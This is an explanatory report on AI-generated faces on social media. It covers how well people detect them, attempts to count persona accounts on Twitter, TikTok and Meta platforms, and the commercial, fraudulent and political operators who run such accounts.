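Even large studies disagree. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites one study in which 50,444 people got about 75% right and another in which 3,002 people in several countries scored slightly below 50% on images. The studies used different pictures as well as different participants. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) ran each prompt several times in the generator Midjourney and kept only the most realistic results. The 165 players of this online test got 54% right.

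| Experiment | Generator | Preparation of the generated pictures | Viewers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues, pairs, no lesson | StyleGAN3 | Faces without hats, glasses or hands in the way | 119 ordinary adults | 42% |
| Kramer and colleagues, invented faces | ChatGPT | One for each photograph, with colour and blur adjusted to match | 110 paid adults, average age 41 | 43% |
| Pavão | Midjourney v7 | The most realistic of several attempts | 165 volunteers | 54% |
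| Sulimani and colleagues | Generated Photos | Matched to photographs, then cropped to the inner face and turned grey | 54 paid adults aged 21 to 50 | 65% |
| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT and Imagen 3 | One for each photograph, with a white patch over one corner of every picture | 1,664 volunteers aged 20 to 69 | 85% |

The most puzzling contrast is between the results of Kramer's team and those of Kim and Kim. The scores in the two experiments are 42 points apart, although both teams took their real faces from the same collection of Flickr portraits and asked ChatGPT for a counterpart to each photograph.

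Age cannot account for this. Even 40 years are worth only about 24 points on a phone, and Kramer's viewers, at 41 on average, were not old. The generator is not enough either, since Kim and Kim's viewers still caught about 80% of the ChatGPT portraits. (The image model inside ChatGPT may have differed. Kramer and colleagues name DALL·E, and Kim and Kim name the newer image function built into GPT-4o.)

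Retouching is a more likely explanation for the difference between the two studies' results. ChatGPT's pictures were cleaner than the Flickr photographs, which varied in lighting and sharpness, so Kramer's team adjusted the colour, brightness, contrast and blur of each generated picture until it resembled its counterpart. Kim and Kim left these differences in place. In their experiment, phone users who said they had looked at texture scored 4 points higher than others, and those who had looked for a painting-like appearance scored 2.4 points higher. Adjusting blur and contrast would weaken those clues. Showing both sets of pictures to the same viewers would show whether retouching explains the difference.

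Viewers' expectations probably played a part as well. Kramer's team told viewers that the set included a few obviously computer-generated images to check their attention. A well-formed face may look real next to a grossly distorted one, and these viewers did lean towards answering "real". Kim and Kim let people practise on four portraits and told them the answers. They also recruited players through online communities and social media, so those players may have been unusually interested in the subject. But Pavão's players, recruited in a similar way, scored 54%, so interest in the subject does not guarantee a high score.

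Some pictures are much harder to judge than others. In Pavão's test, players judged some correctly 87% of the time and others only 26%. An average score therefore depends at least as much on the pictures used as on the people judging them. Experiments with selected or retouched pictures are more relevant to persona accounts, because operators choose what to post and sometimes retouch it, as Aitana López's designers do in Photoshop.

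### How a feed differs from an experiment

These experiments all told viewers that some of the faces were generated, but someone scrolling through Instagram gets no such warning. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) cites a theory that people assume information is authentic until something makes them suspicious. If that is right, people see most generated portraits in a feed without asking whether they are real.

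People also look at a feed quickly. In Pavão's test, participants took 7.3 seconds per picture on average, and fast answers were close to chance while slow ones were more often right. Pavão infers that scrolling would lower accuracy further. This is plausible, but the test did not show it, because people who take their time may be more careful in general. Ivory and colleagues showed 172 people aged 18 to 30 faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, for only 2.75 seconds each, and the viewers still did better than chance. However, they had seen labelled examples first, and they sat at a computer.

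The type of screen also matters. Kramer's team and Gray's team did not allow phones in their experiments, so that viewers could see the faces at a decent size. In Kim and Kim's study, the 1,330 phone users, whose viewing conditions were closest to ordinary ones, scored 3.65 points lower than the computer users.

The largest difference between the experiment and a real feed may be the share of portraits that are generated. Kim and Kim's phone users caught about 84% of the generated portraits, and their overall score implies that they wrongly flagged about 15% of the photographs. Suppose they were just as accurate on a feed where 50 of every 1,000 portraits were generated. They would flag 42 generated portraits and about 143 photographs of real people, so more than three quarters of the portraits they flagged would be real. In the experiment, where half of the portraits were generated, only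 about 15% of those they flagged were real.

Social platforms give viewers one advantage, since a profile shows many pictures of the same person. The nearest equivalent is Kramer's test with three unlabelled pictures, in which viewers mostly failed to find the generated one. The other two pictures in that test were real photographs, whereas a persona's pictures may all be generated and consistent with one another.

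### Flaws that disappeared and patterns that remain

Guides to spotting fake faces used to list distorted teeth, glasses that merged into the skin, ears that did not attach properly, and backgrounds that bled into the hair. Gilbert reports that such errors have become far less common. Someone running a fake account can also discard the pictures that contain them. The absence of an obvious error, such as a sixth finger, is therefore very weak evidence that the person is real.

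Training people to look for flaws has had weak results, both in the experiment by Gray and colleagues and in other studies. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman and colleagues (2025) gave some of their 184 participants a short training session. The trained participants' accuracy rose by 3.69 points. They caught more generated faces but became worse at recognising real ones. According to Gray and colleagues, earlier work on passport photographs that blend two people's faces found that training helped when the blends contained obvious errors, such as blurred hair, but did not help once researchers had removed those errors.

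Generated faces are still, on average, more symmetrical, better proportioned, more attractive and less distinctive than real ones. An article in Scientific American explains that a generator composes a new face from patterns shared across millions, so the result tends towards the typical. In the experiment by Sulimani and colleagues, viewers rated generated faces 4.58 out of 7 for attractiveness and real faces 3.55. A smaller difference is that generated faces tend to look less emotional, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*.

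Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, built a training programme on this tendency. They directed people's attention to six qualities of the whole face, without explaining how to use them: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The team tested 45 people before and after training, on faces that had not appeared in the training. Everyone improved, the best came close to perfect, and average accuracy nearly doubled.

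The participants' average accuracy nearly doubled, so it probably started below 50%, as hyperrealism predicts. They were already reacting to symmetry and averageness but took them as signs of a real person. The training may have worked so well because reversing that interpretation is much easier than learning to see something new. Participants' confidence began to match their accuracy only after the training. A control group that took the test twice without training ruled out practice alone as the cause of the improvement, and a team in Canada got similar gains online.

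Dawel and colleagues used only StyleGAN faces in their training, and Dawel told the Australian National University's magazine that whether the skill carries over to other generators is still an open question. A diffusion model working from a reference photograph generates faces differently from a GAN, and an operator can ask for a crooked nose. ANU also reports that the team is working on making the benefits last. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a short programme that still helped people 20 days later.

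Even if every generator tends to produce symmetrical, attractive faces, a tendency across many faces isn't enough to tell whether a particular one is generated. Many real people have such faces, and they are probably more common among influencers than in the general population. Photographers, make-up and beauty filters make their faces look even more regular and attractive in pictures. A viewer who treated symmetry as proof would mistake many real models for generated ones.

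### Judging together

Several people might identify generated faces better than one person, but laboratory results are mixed. Gray and colleagues cite one study in which combining several viewers' answers improved detection and another in which it did not. Online communities work slightly differently because their members can read and answer one another.

On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, members post pictures, videos and sound clips and debate whether AI made them. Some posters already know the answer and are testing the others. After 12 hours, a bot turns the comments into a score between "real" and "AI" and asks the poster for the correct answer. Elmas (2026) compared the scores with the posters' answers for 285 posts in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*. The posts covered all kinds of subjects, including digital art, so the result is not specific to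 faces.

The community was right 72.3% of the time. It caught 95 of the 119 generated items (80%) and wrongly flagged 55 of the 166 real ones (33%). Calling every item real would have been right 58% of the time. Photographs were harder to judge than videos. The items were difficult by design because people posted them as challenges. Only 37% of the posters revealed the answer, so the sample may favour certain kinds of posts.

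Viewers in the experiments by Gray's and Kramer's teams tended to answer "real", but members of the forum that Elmas studied tend to answer "AI". Spending time looking for fakes apparently made them more suspicious of everything. Over the year of the study, the odds that they would wrongly flag a real item rose by about 16% a month. They also seemed to catch more of the generated items, so their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

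A group's majority can be wrong when its members share a bias. Elmas found that comments giving a verdict with a reason were individually right 66% of the time. On posts with three such comments, the majority was right only 45% of the time, mostly because two suspicious members outvoted a third who correctly thought the item was real. On posts with four or more, the majority was right 85% of the time. The last two figures come from only 20 and 27 posts, so the exact percentages mean little. Members can also see earlier comments, so some may just be agreeing with them.

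About 70% of the reasoned comments pointed to something visible or audible, such as hands, lighting or a strange voice. Only 4% traced the item to its source, for instance with a reverse image search, though this share would probably be higher if the forum's rules let members post the answer to a challenge. Yet 21% of the bot's summaries of whole discussions mentioned such evidence, because one member who finds the source can settle the question for everyone. A mistaken claim about the source can sway a discussion just as easily, so Elmas suggests that platforms weigh how credible such claims are instead of counting votes. People with first-hand knowledge of the subject, such as a horse owner commenting on how a horse moves, concluded "AI" less often than other members and may have corrected some false alarms.

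## How many accounts show people who do not exist?

Nobody knows how many persona accounts exist today. The best counts come from Twitter (now X) in 2023 and cover only accounts with a GAN portrait as their profile picture, which made up between one in 5,000 and one in 2,000 active accounts. Since then, researchers have mostly measured posts, and platforms have published totals for fake accounts of every kind.

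### Looking for eyes in the same place

StyleGAN's developers trained it on portraits they had cropped and rotated so that the eyes, nose and mouth always fell at the same points. The faces it generates keep that layout, so their eyes line up when several are overlaid.

Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, turned this habit into a test. Software finds the eyes in a profile picture and expresses their positions as fractions of the picture's width and height. The picture then gets a score:

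G = (left eye's distance from its expected position + right eye's distance from its expected position) / (2√2)

G measures how far the eyes in a picture are from their expected positions, which are averages from 10,000 generated faces. The distance is divided by √2, the greatest possible distance in a square with sides of length 1, so G lies between 0 and 1. A picture with no face, or with several, gets 1. The team treated anything below 0.02 as suspicious, which allows each eye to be about 11 pixels off in a picture 400 pixels wide. At that cut-off, the test caught 99.4% of 1,420 Twitter accounts that the team already knew had GAN faces.

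On 1 June 2023, researchers collected the profile pictures of 254,275 accounts from Twitter's live feed of 1% of all posts. A test that looks for eyes in the position typical of GAN-generated faces flagged 1,181 of them. Most were ordinary photographs whose eyes happened to be in that position, so two of the researchers inspected every flagged picture for flaws such as an impossible hat or an earring that merged with the ear. Both were highly confident that 54 of the pictures came from a GAN (0.021% of the sample), and both considered 113, including those 54, at least likely to have (0.044%). Twitter had about 40.2 million active accounts on one day in September 2022, so at these rates between 8,537 and 17,864 accounts active each day would have GAN-generated profile pictures.

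### Fifteen million profile pictures

*AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2024) used the same live feed but a much larger sample and a trained detector. Over nine days in March 2023, the team collected 14,989,385 profile pictures, leaving out accounts that still had Twitter's default image. Software discarded the 57% that had no face or only a small one. The detector, trained on faces generated by This Person Does Not Exist and on real portraits, checked the remaining 6.5 million. Twitter shrinks and compresses uploaded pictures, which confused existing detectors, so the team had uploaded its training pictures to Twitter and downloaded them again.

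The detector flagged 7,723 pictures, or 0.052%. To estimate its errors, the researchers took a random tenth of the collection and labelled the 1,000 highest-scoring pictures by hand. They concluded that the detector missed about 3% of the GAN faces and that 1.4% of the pictures it flagged were real photographs. Correcting for both errors gives about 7,850 pictures, which is still 0.052%.

Ricker's team also tried the eye test on its own collection. The test missed 440 generated faces because zooming or cropping had moved the eyes. The team also criticised it for false alarms, which by the team's count made up 85.86% of the flagged pictures. The true figure is nearer 90%, since the team seems to have added the 54 near-certain cases to the 113 that already included them. Yang's team removed these false alarms by hand, but nobody could do that for 15 million pictures.

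### What the Twitter counts missed

Both teams looked only for GAN portraits. Diffusion models can put the eyes anywhere in a picture, and their users can ask for a full-length figure or a face in profile, so the eye test doesn't work on their pictures. The detector from Ricker's team was similarly limited because it was trained on faces from one website. The team expected that site to be the main source, since it was free and instant while other generators required money or technical skill. That was reasonable in March 2023, seven months after the release of Stable Diffusion, but it no longer holds now that a picture costs a few cents.

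The counts were low for other reasons too. Yang's team counted a picture as generated only if both researchers agreed, and neither team looked beyond profile pictures, so both missed accounts that showed generated people only in their posts. The feed was also more likely to include accounts that posted often. Over nine days, a 1% sample of posts has about a 9% chance of including an account that posts once a day and about a 60% chance of including one that posts ten times a day. The typical account with a GAN face posted less than the typical real one (0.95 against 3.68 posts a day), so the sample probably underrepresented such accounts.

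The count could also be too high. A real person who wants to stay anonymous may use a generated face, and that account is not a persona account in the sense used here. The total depends too on whether the sample includes a large network. About a quarter of the 7,723 accounts had exactly 106 followers, which suggests that one operation ran them, and a sample from a different month might have included none of them.

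Nobody has been able to repeat either count, because Twitter ended free access to its data in June 2023. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of detection research, still cites the two Twitter studies for the prevalence of generated profile pictures.

### Counting posts instead

Posts are easier to count, because anyone can search a platform and look at the results. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) did this for the European non-profit AI Forensics in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*. In June 2025 they set up new accounts that appeared to be in Spain, Germany and Poland, and searched TikTok and Instagram for hashtags about Donald Trump, Volodymyr Zelensky, the Pope, health and history. Two people judged each of the top 30 results for every hashtag without seeing its caption or any label.

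On TikTok, 183 of 720 results were wholly or partly synthetic on 16 June and 161 of 690 on 26 June, or about a quarter each time. For Instagram, the study's text gives 4.9%, but its table lists 19 synthetic posts among 690 results, or 2.8%. On 26 June the synthetic share of TikTok results varied widely by topic, from 2.6% for health hashtags in Poland to 40% for history hashtags in Germany. Many of the synthetic posts showed no invented person. Some depicted Trump as a toddler, and others showed an explosion or the inside of the human body.

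In a more recent measurement, covering August 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and checked 500 of them by hand. Of the 400 that came from searches for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", 43 (11%) were deepfakes in the broad sense of the AI Act, which includes fabricated war footage. This does not mean that synthetic content has declined since 2025, because the two teams searched for different words and counted different things. Rijsbosch and colleagues warn against reading their figures as platform-wide rates. They also counted only posts with clear signs of AI generation, and five posts in which they found no such signs had a platform's AI label.

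### Why a share of posts is not a share of accounts

Suppose that persona accounts produce a share s of all posts and that each of them posts r times as often as an ordinary account. Their share of accounts is then

share of accounts = s / (s + r × (1 − s))

If a quarter of posts come from persona accounts, the result depends almost entirely on r:

| Posts by a persona account for each post by an ordinary account | Persona accounts as a share of all accounts |
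|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 3.2% |
| 50 | 0.7% |

None of these studies measured r, but there are signs that a few busy accounts make most of the synthetic content. Of 140 different synthetic videos that Stanusch and colleagues found on TikTok, 121 came from accounts whose ten latest posts were all synthetic. TikTok's ranking software chooses the top 30 search results, so the share of synthetic videos among them reflects what searchers see, not what people upload. The team also counted a video again whenever it appeared in another search or country, and about 31% of the TikTok results were such repeats.

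The share of accounts that post generated images can also be larger than the share of images that are generated. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied posts about the US election from July to September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o, used as a detector, classified 12% of the images as generated, but 21% of the accounts that posted images (88,045 of 414,541) had shared at least one generated image. About a tenth of the accounts that spread images shared 80% of the generated ones. Most of the 88,045 had therefore shared only a few, and an account that shares a generated picture of a politician is not necessarily a fake persona.

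### What platforms' removal totals count

Platforms can see much more than outside researchers. In its report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) said it acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. VAB, a trade group for television and video companies that compete with Meta for advertising, put the year's total at 3.5 billion, according to PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds*.

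These totals count the accounts Meta removes over a period, so they can be huge even if few fake accounts exist at any moment. In the fourth quarter Meta removed about 12 million a day. About 83,000 would have existed at once if each had lasted ten minutes, and 120 million if each had lasted ten days. Meta's estimate of how many remain is more informative. The company put fake accounts at about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth.

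Even that estimate does not give the number of invented people. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines fake accounts as those created with malicious intent to break its rules, together with personal profiles that represent a business or a pet. The definition does not depend on whether a face is generated, stolen or missing, and a properly labelled persona presumably does not count as fake. Meta also leaves out the millions of sign-up attempts it blocks each day.

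Some removals are also mistakes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of the year, which implies that roughly one action in eleven or twelve was wrong. Those averages cover all of Meta's rules, so the rate for fake accounts may differ. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that people who lose an account this way often have to appeal to another AI system. Comparisons over time may also become harder, because Meta plans to use AI tools to measure how common violations are, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

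Other totals classify accounts by what their operators did. Meta (2026) announced on 4 December that it had removed over 1.8 million accounts in three months for suspected sextortion (blackmail over intimate pictures). Some of the blackmailers may have used generated faces, but the total does not separate them from those who used stolen photographs. *Meta cracks down on Facebook content fraud, deletes 500,000 accounts* (Akintaro, 2025) reported that Meta also removed about 10 million profiles in the first half of 2025 for impersonating large content producers, who are real people.

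LinkedIn blocked or removed more than 121 million fake accounts in 2023, and its users had to deal with about 428,000 of them, according to *Fake Accounts Are Getting Way More Common on LinkedIn (Data)*, a blog post from Besedo, which sells content moderation. The larger figure includes accounts that LinkedIn stopped at registration, which Meta would not count. For the first half of 2026, Social Media Today reported a significant jump in LinkedIn's enforcement against inauthentic activity in the EU, a category that combines AI-generated profiles with automated comments.

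The EU also requires platforms to file their moderation decisions in a public database. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that, of the four platforms they studied, only Instagram's filings allowed a useful breakdown for synthetic media. Synthetic media accounted for 9.31% of Instagram's moderation decisions between January 2025 and September 2026, a share that depends on what Instagram chose to act on.

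### What a sound estimate would need

A sound estimate would need a large random sample of accounts, including those that rarely post. If 0.05% of accounts were persona accounts, a sample of 10,000 would contain about five. To get within a fifth of the true figure with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 96 persona accounts, which means sampling roughly 190,000 accounts. They would have to examine both posts and profile pictures.

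They could not inspect that many accounts by hand, so they would need a detector and a correction for its errors:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

If a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 1.05% of accounts, the true share is about 0.056%. If the false positive rate is really 1.05%, the true share is zero. When these accounts are this rare, researchers have to know the false positive rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point, or use a detector that almost never flags a real person. They would also have to measure the detection rate on pictures from current generators after the platform has compressed them, as Ricker's team did for GAN faces. Checking flagged pictures by eye worked for GAN portraits with melted earrings, but would work much less well now that such flaws are rare.

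It is also hard to establish which accounts are fake. Some researchers have treated deleted accounts as fake and surviving ones as real. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) criticise this shortcut in *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* because careful operators can keep an account for years and real people close theirs for many reasons. For example, Twitter had suspended 52% of the accounts with GAN faces nine months after Ricker and colleagues collected the pictures, so a researcher who relied on suspensions would have missed nearly half.

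Platforms hold better evidence, such as sign-up records and the histories of accounts they have removed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to data, but according to Rijsbosch and colleagues, the research interfaces leave out even the AI labels that ordinary users can see. Instagram could publish a useful count of profiles with its "AI-generated profile" label without giving anyone access to its data. That figure would count accounts, though only those whose operators disclose their use of AI.

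## Who runs these accounts, and what do they gain?

Most of the operators whom journalists have identified run persona accounts for money. They include modelling agencies, supplement sellers, students and fraudsters, and their income comes from brands, shoppers, subscribers, victims or the platforms. Political operators may be more common than this record suggests, because an account meant only to change opinions doesn't need to link to a shop or payment page that a reporter could follow, as an account that earns money does.

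### Sponsored characters with a label

Operators of disclosed virtual influencers earn money much as human influencers do, by building an audience that brands pay to reach. CX Network's *Virtual influencers being used for customer acquisition* reports that Prada, Dior, Burberry and Calvin Klein have all used Lil Miquela, a computer-drawn teenager with 2.7 million Instagram followers and a reported net worth of more than $10 million. That figure is presumably a guess at her value to her makers, since a fictional character can't own anything.

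Aitana López's agency also sells paid chats and adult pictures of her. Press reports have put her income at between €4,000 and €10,000 a month. Even €10,000, shared among a studio of five, is only €2,000 each before costs, so the character probably also serves as an advertisement for the agency's other work.

One person can also run such a character. Jae Young Joon, a muscular young man who tries on sheet masks and sings karaoke with friends, has more than 320,000 Instagram followers, WIRED's *These AI Thirst Trap Creators Say They’re Misunderstood* reported in April 2026. The account sometimes promotes an album released under the character's name. Luc Thierry, a Canadian, created him and labeled the profile "AI generated", but many followers miss the label or play along, according to a summary by AI Directory.

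### Advertisements that look like personal posts

An advertiser who wants a paid post to look like a customer's recommendation has a reason to hide that the customer doesn't exist. The Guardian reported in June 2026 that a photo app called Once, an interior design app called Maket and a Dubai clothing retailer, Ashle, had used generated models this way. According to CX Network, the newspaper also interviewed a company that brands hire to make such material. The company makes clips of generated people putting on sunscreen or unwrapping a parcel, which the brands pass off as "user-generated".

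It is hard to say how common this is. A former celebrity manager who now creates such accounts told The Guardian that 40% to 60% of the content from some big brands is artificial, but this is an estimate from someone who sells the service.

The most detailed case is Goose, a dating app that launched in June 2026 as a rival to Grindr. In *Goose, a New Gay Dating App, Appears to Be a Psyop*, Dickson (2026) reported for WIRED on more than two dozen Instagram accounts fronted by attractive young men. All dated from May or June and had only a few posts. Their operators followed gay men, then sent them a direct message or added them to "Close Friends", a list that lets an account show temporary posts to selected people. Both methods were used to give the men a code for joining Goose. One of them, Dalton Bauer, received three identically worded messages in a week. Detection software found Google's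 invisible watermark for AI images in the profile pictures of several of the accounts.

A new dating app is of little use to its first users because there is hardly anyone to meet, so its owners have good reason to pay for early sign-ups. Goose reached fourth place among free lifestyle apps in Apple's store when it launched. Dickson thinks the accounts probably contributed, but nobody has measured how many users they brought in.

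The evidence about who ran the accounts that WIRED found is circumstantial. Goose's co-founder David Aliagas had advertised on Instagram for "ambassadors" for a new app, who would each manage three Instagram accounts for four hours a day. The pay was $1,800 to $2,100 a month, or $15 to $17.50 an hour for someone who worked every day. Aliagas also offered $100 for existing secondary accounts. If ambassadors ran the accounts, Goose would have needed at least eight of them, at $14,400 or more a month, far more than the pictures would have cost. However, the advertisements did not mention AI, and nobody at Goose answered WIRED's questions.

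About six weeks later the other co-founder, Derek Chadwick, left the company. Metro Weekly's *Derek Chadwick Leaves Gay App Goose Over Conflicting Vision* reported that he wanted to be able to stand behind anything that carried his name and face. In a statement, the company thanked him and referred to its "next phase of growth".

### Generated doctors and healers

Supplement sellers use personas because buyers can't easily check whether a supplement works, so they rely on the person recommending it. Melanskia, an AI-generated Amish woman, has more than 300,000 Instagram followers, and her account does not disclose that she is generated. She warns against shop-bought food and recommends a drink mix called Modern Antidote, which costs just under $50 a jar on Amazon. The Star's *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, identifies the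 brand's owner as Josemaria Silvestrini, a 28-year-old who runs it from Shanghai while studying for a master's degree.

More than three dozen independent creators, not Silvestrini, make the videos and post them on what appear to be personal accounts. The company has not tested the product in a clinical study, but Silvestrini plans to pay for one once there is enough money.

Creators can earn money from videos in which AI-generated people promote products, such as the brand Rosabella's moringa and beetroot supplements. When a viewer buys through the video's link to TikTok's built-in shop, the creator receives a commission. *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements*, an article by the technology news site 404 Media, describes one creator, Harry Chang, who adapted a script from another account and generated two women to present it. The video drew 1.3 million views, and Chang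 claimed to have made $67,420 from it, or about five cents a view. Rosabella's founder, who goes by Luca Washenko, said the brand had paid creators more than $400,000 in one month. Both men use such figures to attract other creators, so the true sums may be lower.

Commissions also put some distance between the brand and the claims in the videos. A competitor, Humann, sued Rosabella's parent company, Ambrosia Brands, in February 2026 over hundreds of TikTok videos and advertisements, many featuring AI-generated "doctors". Humann says Ambrosia coached the creators in a private chat group. Ambrosia replied that Humann had not shown that Ambrosia caused or materially contributed to what other people posted. But a LinkedIn page connected to Washenko advertised for editors to make ten AI videos a day from preset scripts, which suggests some of the production was in-house. Rosabella had earlier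 told 404 Media that it used no AI-generated accounts.

In July 2026 The New York Times reported on hundreds of supplement advertisements featuring AI-generated physicians and practitioners of Eastern medicine, with invented credentials and offices. McEvoy (2026), in *The Council for Responsible Nutrition Responds to NYT's AI Wellness Influencer Investigation*, notes that anonymous companies run many of the brands. The advertisements seemed to target older women, according to the newspaper's summary, quoted in beSpacific's *The Fake Influencers Selling Wellness on Your Feed*.

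Indicator's *AI-generated doctors are dispensing dubious health advice* counted more than two dozen health accounts with over 8.5 million followers between them, including 1.3 million for a "Dr. Valentine" in surgical scrubs. Indicator also traced a large number of AI-made health posts to a real German doctor, who worked under a pseudonym and used the posts to sell books.

### Paid adult subscriptions

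Some operators make money by selling a persona's content on a subscription site. The six Instagram accounts for @ayannasoblack and similar characters together had about a million followers. According to Indicator, their operators used fake pictures with celebrities to reach new people, then bikini pictures to keep them interested. A link led to Fanvue, a subscription site that permits AI-generated performers, where followers could pay for explicit pictures and, presumably, for chats and requests. Five of the six accounts had a Fanvue page.

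Two weeks later Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, reported ten more accounts with nearly three million followers between them. One of them, @jessicaa.foster, had attracted a million followers on Instagram with images of an invented soldier in uniform, posing with Donald Trump and Lionel Messi. The persona also had a page on OnlyFans, whose rules on AI are stricter than Fanvue's. OnlyFans told Indicator that the page belonged to a creator who had proved her identity. The pictures sold there appeared to show a real woman who kept her face out of the frame.

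Indicator did not report what these operators earn, but very few subscribers would cover the cost of generating the content. Before the site takes its share, eleven people paying $10 a month would cover the roughly $100 cost of daily pictures and clips calculated earlier.

Some operators generate only the face. 404 Media's *Inside the Booming 'AI Pimping' Industry* describes hundreds of Instagram accounts that took videos from real models and adult performers and put generated faces on them. The operators earned money through links to dating sites, AI apps and subscription services.

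### Views, followers and accounts for sale

Engagement farmers make money from platform payments or by selling their accounts, so they don't need to sell anything to their followers. The Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es investigated 550 TikTok accounts that had posted more than 5,800 AI-generated videos of protests in 18 countries. Most showed marching crowds, and some showed a person speaking angrily or tearfully to the camera. The videos drew more than 89 million views, an average of about 15,000 each. A few reached four million, so the typical video probably had far fewer than the average.

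Someone who runs at least three of the accounts in Maldita.es' *TikTok polarization industry* (2026) said they look for a country in the news and post emotional videos about it until an account has 10,000 followers. The account can then apply to join TikTok's Creator Rewards Program, which pays for videos longer than a minute. The operator put the income at $1,000 to $1,500 a month. More than 60 of the 550 accounts had passed 10,000 followers, and the rest had not yet qualified.

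Operators can also sell their accounts, which are worth more the more followers they have. TikTok forbids this, but some operators advertise accounts for sale in their profiles, and there are websites for buying and selling them. Payouts depend on the account's country, and Indicator's *TikTok's rewards program has incentivized a thriving marketplace for US accounts* describes a resulting market in Brazil for American accounts and tax numbers.

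Political conviction plays little part in why people run these accounts. One account posted videos for both candidates in Chile's 2025 presidential election within hours of each other. Others had tried videos of babies or fortune-telling before they found that protests attracted more viewers. But Maldita.es' *TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere* (2026) warns that an account whose audience is sorted by political views would be useful to anyone planning to interfere in an election, and that such accounts are already for sale. It does not report a sale to a political buyer.

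The same business exists on YouTube. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's disinformation research group DFRLab, describes more than two dozen channels with AI-generated newsreaders and scripts written by language models. One channel, Expert News, falsely announced in January 2026 that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv.

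### Crypto and romance fraud

Fraudsters can also use an audience built on war news. ZachXBT, an anonymous investigator who traces cryptocurrency payments, described a network of about ten accounts on X. BeInCrypto's *If Meme Coin Scammers Can Do This* reports that the operators bought accounts that already had followers, gave them generated personas, and posted sensational political and war stories several times a day. The accounts reposted one another, and larger accounts spread the stories by replying.

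On 22 February 2026 all ten accounts promoted a cryptocurrency token called $ORAMAMA, which they never mentioned again. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Personas Drive Viral Crypto Scams on X* classes the activity as "pump-and-dump", a scheme in which organisers buy a token while it is cheap, persuade followers to buy it, and sell once those purchases raise the price. The followers are left with a token that hardly anyone wants. ZachXBT estimated a six-figure profit. The link between the accounts and the token is fairly solid because the payments are on a public ledger, but the ledger does not include the recipients' names.

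Romance fraud takes longer, since the fraudster has to win one person's trust and someone or something has to keep answering the victim for months. *Week 14* (2026), from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a case in which the fraudster used a supposed medical emergency to pressure the victim. Such fraudsters increasingly support their stories with generated pictures. Others pose as successful crypto investors and steer the victim to a professional-looking investment site that criminals control. Axios' *4 romance scams to watch out for this V-Day* (2026) reports that fraudsters also hire people as "models" and use deepfakes in live video calls.

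An operator can also profit from lonely people without talking to them. In *Fauxmantic Overtures*, published in March 2026, Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, identified 76 accounts, groups and pages on six platforms that advertised partners who did not exist, mostly attractive older women. Their links led to 26 small dating sites. When people tried to register, those sites redirected them to one of ten larger sites. Graphika connected these larger sites to SuccessfulMatch.com, Inc., a Delaware company, through legal notices, shared code and the redirects.

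Graphika calls this a scam, though the dating services do exist and one of their apps has more than 500,000 downloads. Users complain about expensive subscriptions. The report's strongest evidence is of advertising with invented people. Some of the 26 sites probably belong to outsiders who are rewarded for each sign-up, so, as with Rosabella, the company that collects the fees may not control all of the advertising.

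### State influence operations

Governments and their proxies use fake accounts to change what people believe or do, so their operations leave no sale to trace. In September 2020, Facebook removed a small network that it linked to people from Russia's Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company that had posed as American voters during the 2016 election. The operators had set up a news site called Peace Data with invented editors, whose portraits came from a GAN. Posing as these editors, they recruited real freelance journalists, who did not know whom they were working for. Facebook began investigating after the FBI told it about activity outside its platform.

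Without such evidence, it is much harder to say who is responsible. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) identified at least 25 accounts that appeared to coordinate AI-generated videos against Moldova's ruling party and its president, Maia Sandu. The operators were also trying to draw people to protests planned for 25 March.

A call to protest doesn't prove a political motive, because some of the engagement farmers in Maldita's investigation also announced protests on particular dates. The Moldovan accounts had a consistent target, which the Chilean example lacked. That consistency makes a political aim more likely, but a domestic party, a foreign government or a paid contractor could have run the accounts.

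### The dispute over 304 pro-Trump accounts

The same uncertainty surrounds a much larger case in the United States. In January 2026 The New York Times began tracking TikTok videos in which generated people praised Donald Trump, and by April it had found at least 304 accounts posting them. The article, which The Star reprinted, describes three videos that show different women at a racetrack, a stadium and a basketball court but share the line "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." None of the accounts the newspaper reviewed disclosed using AI.

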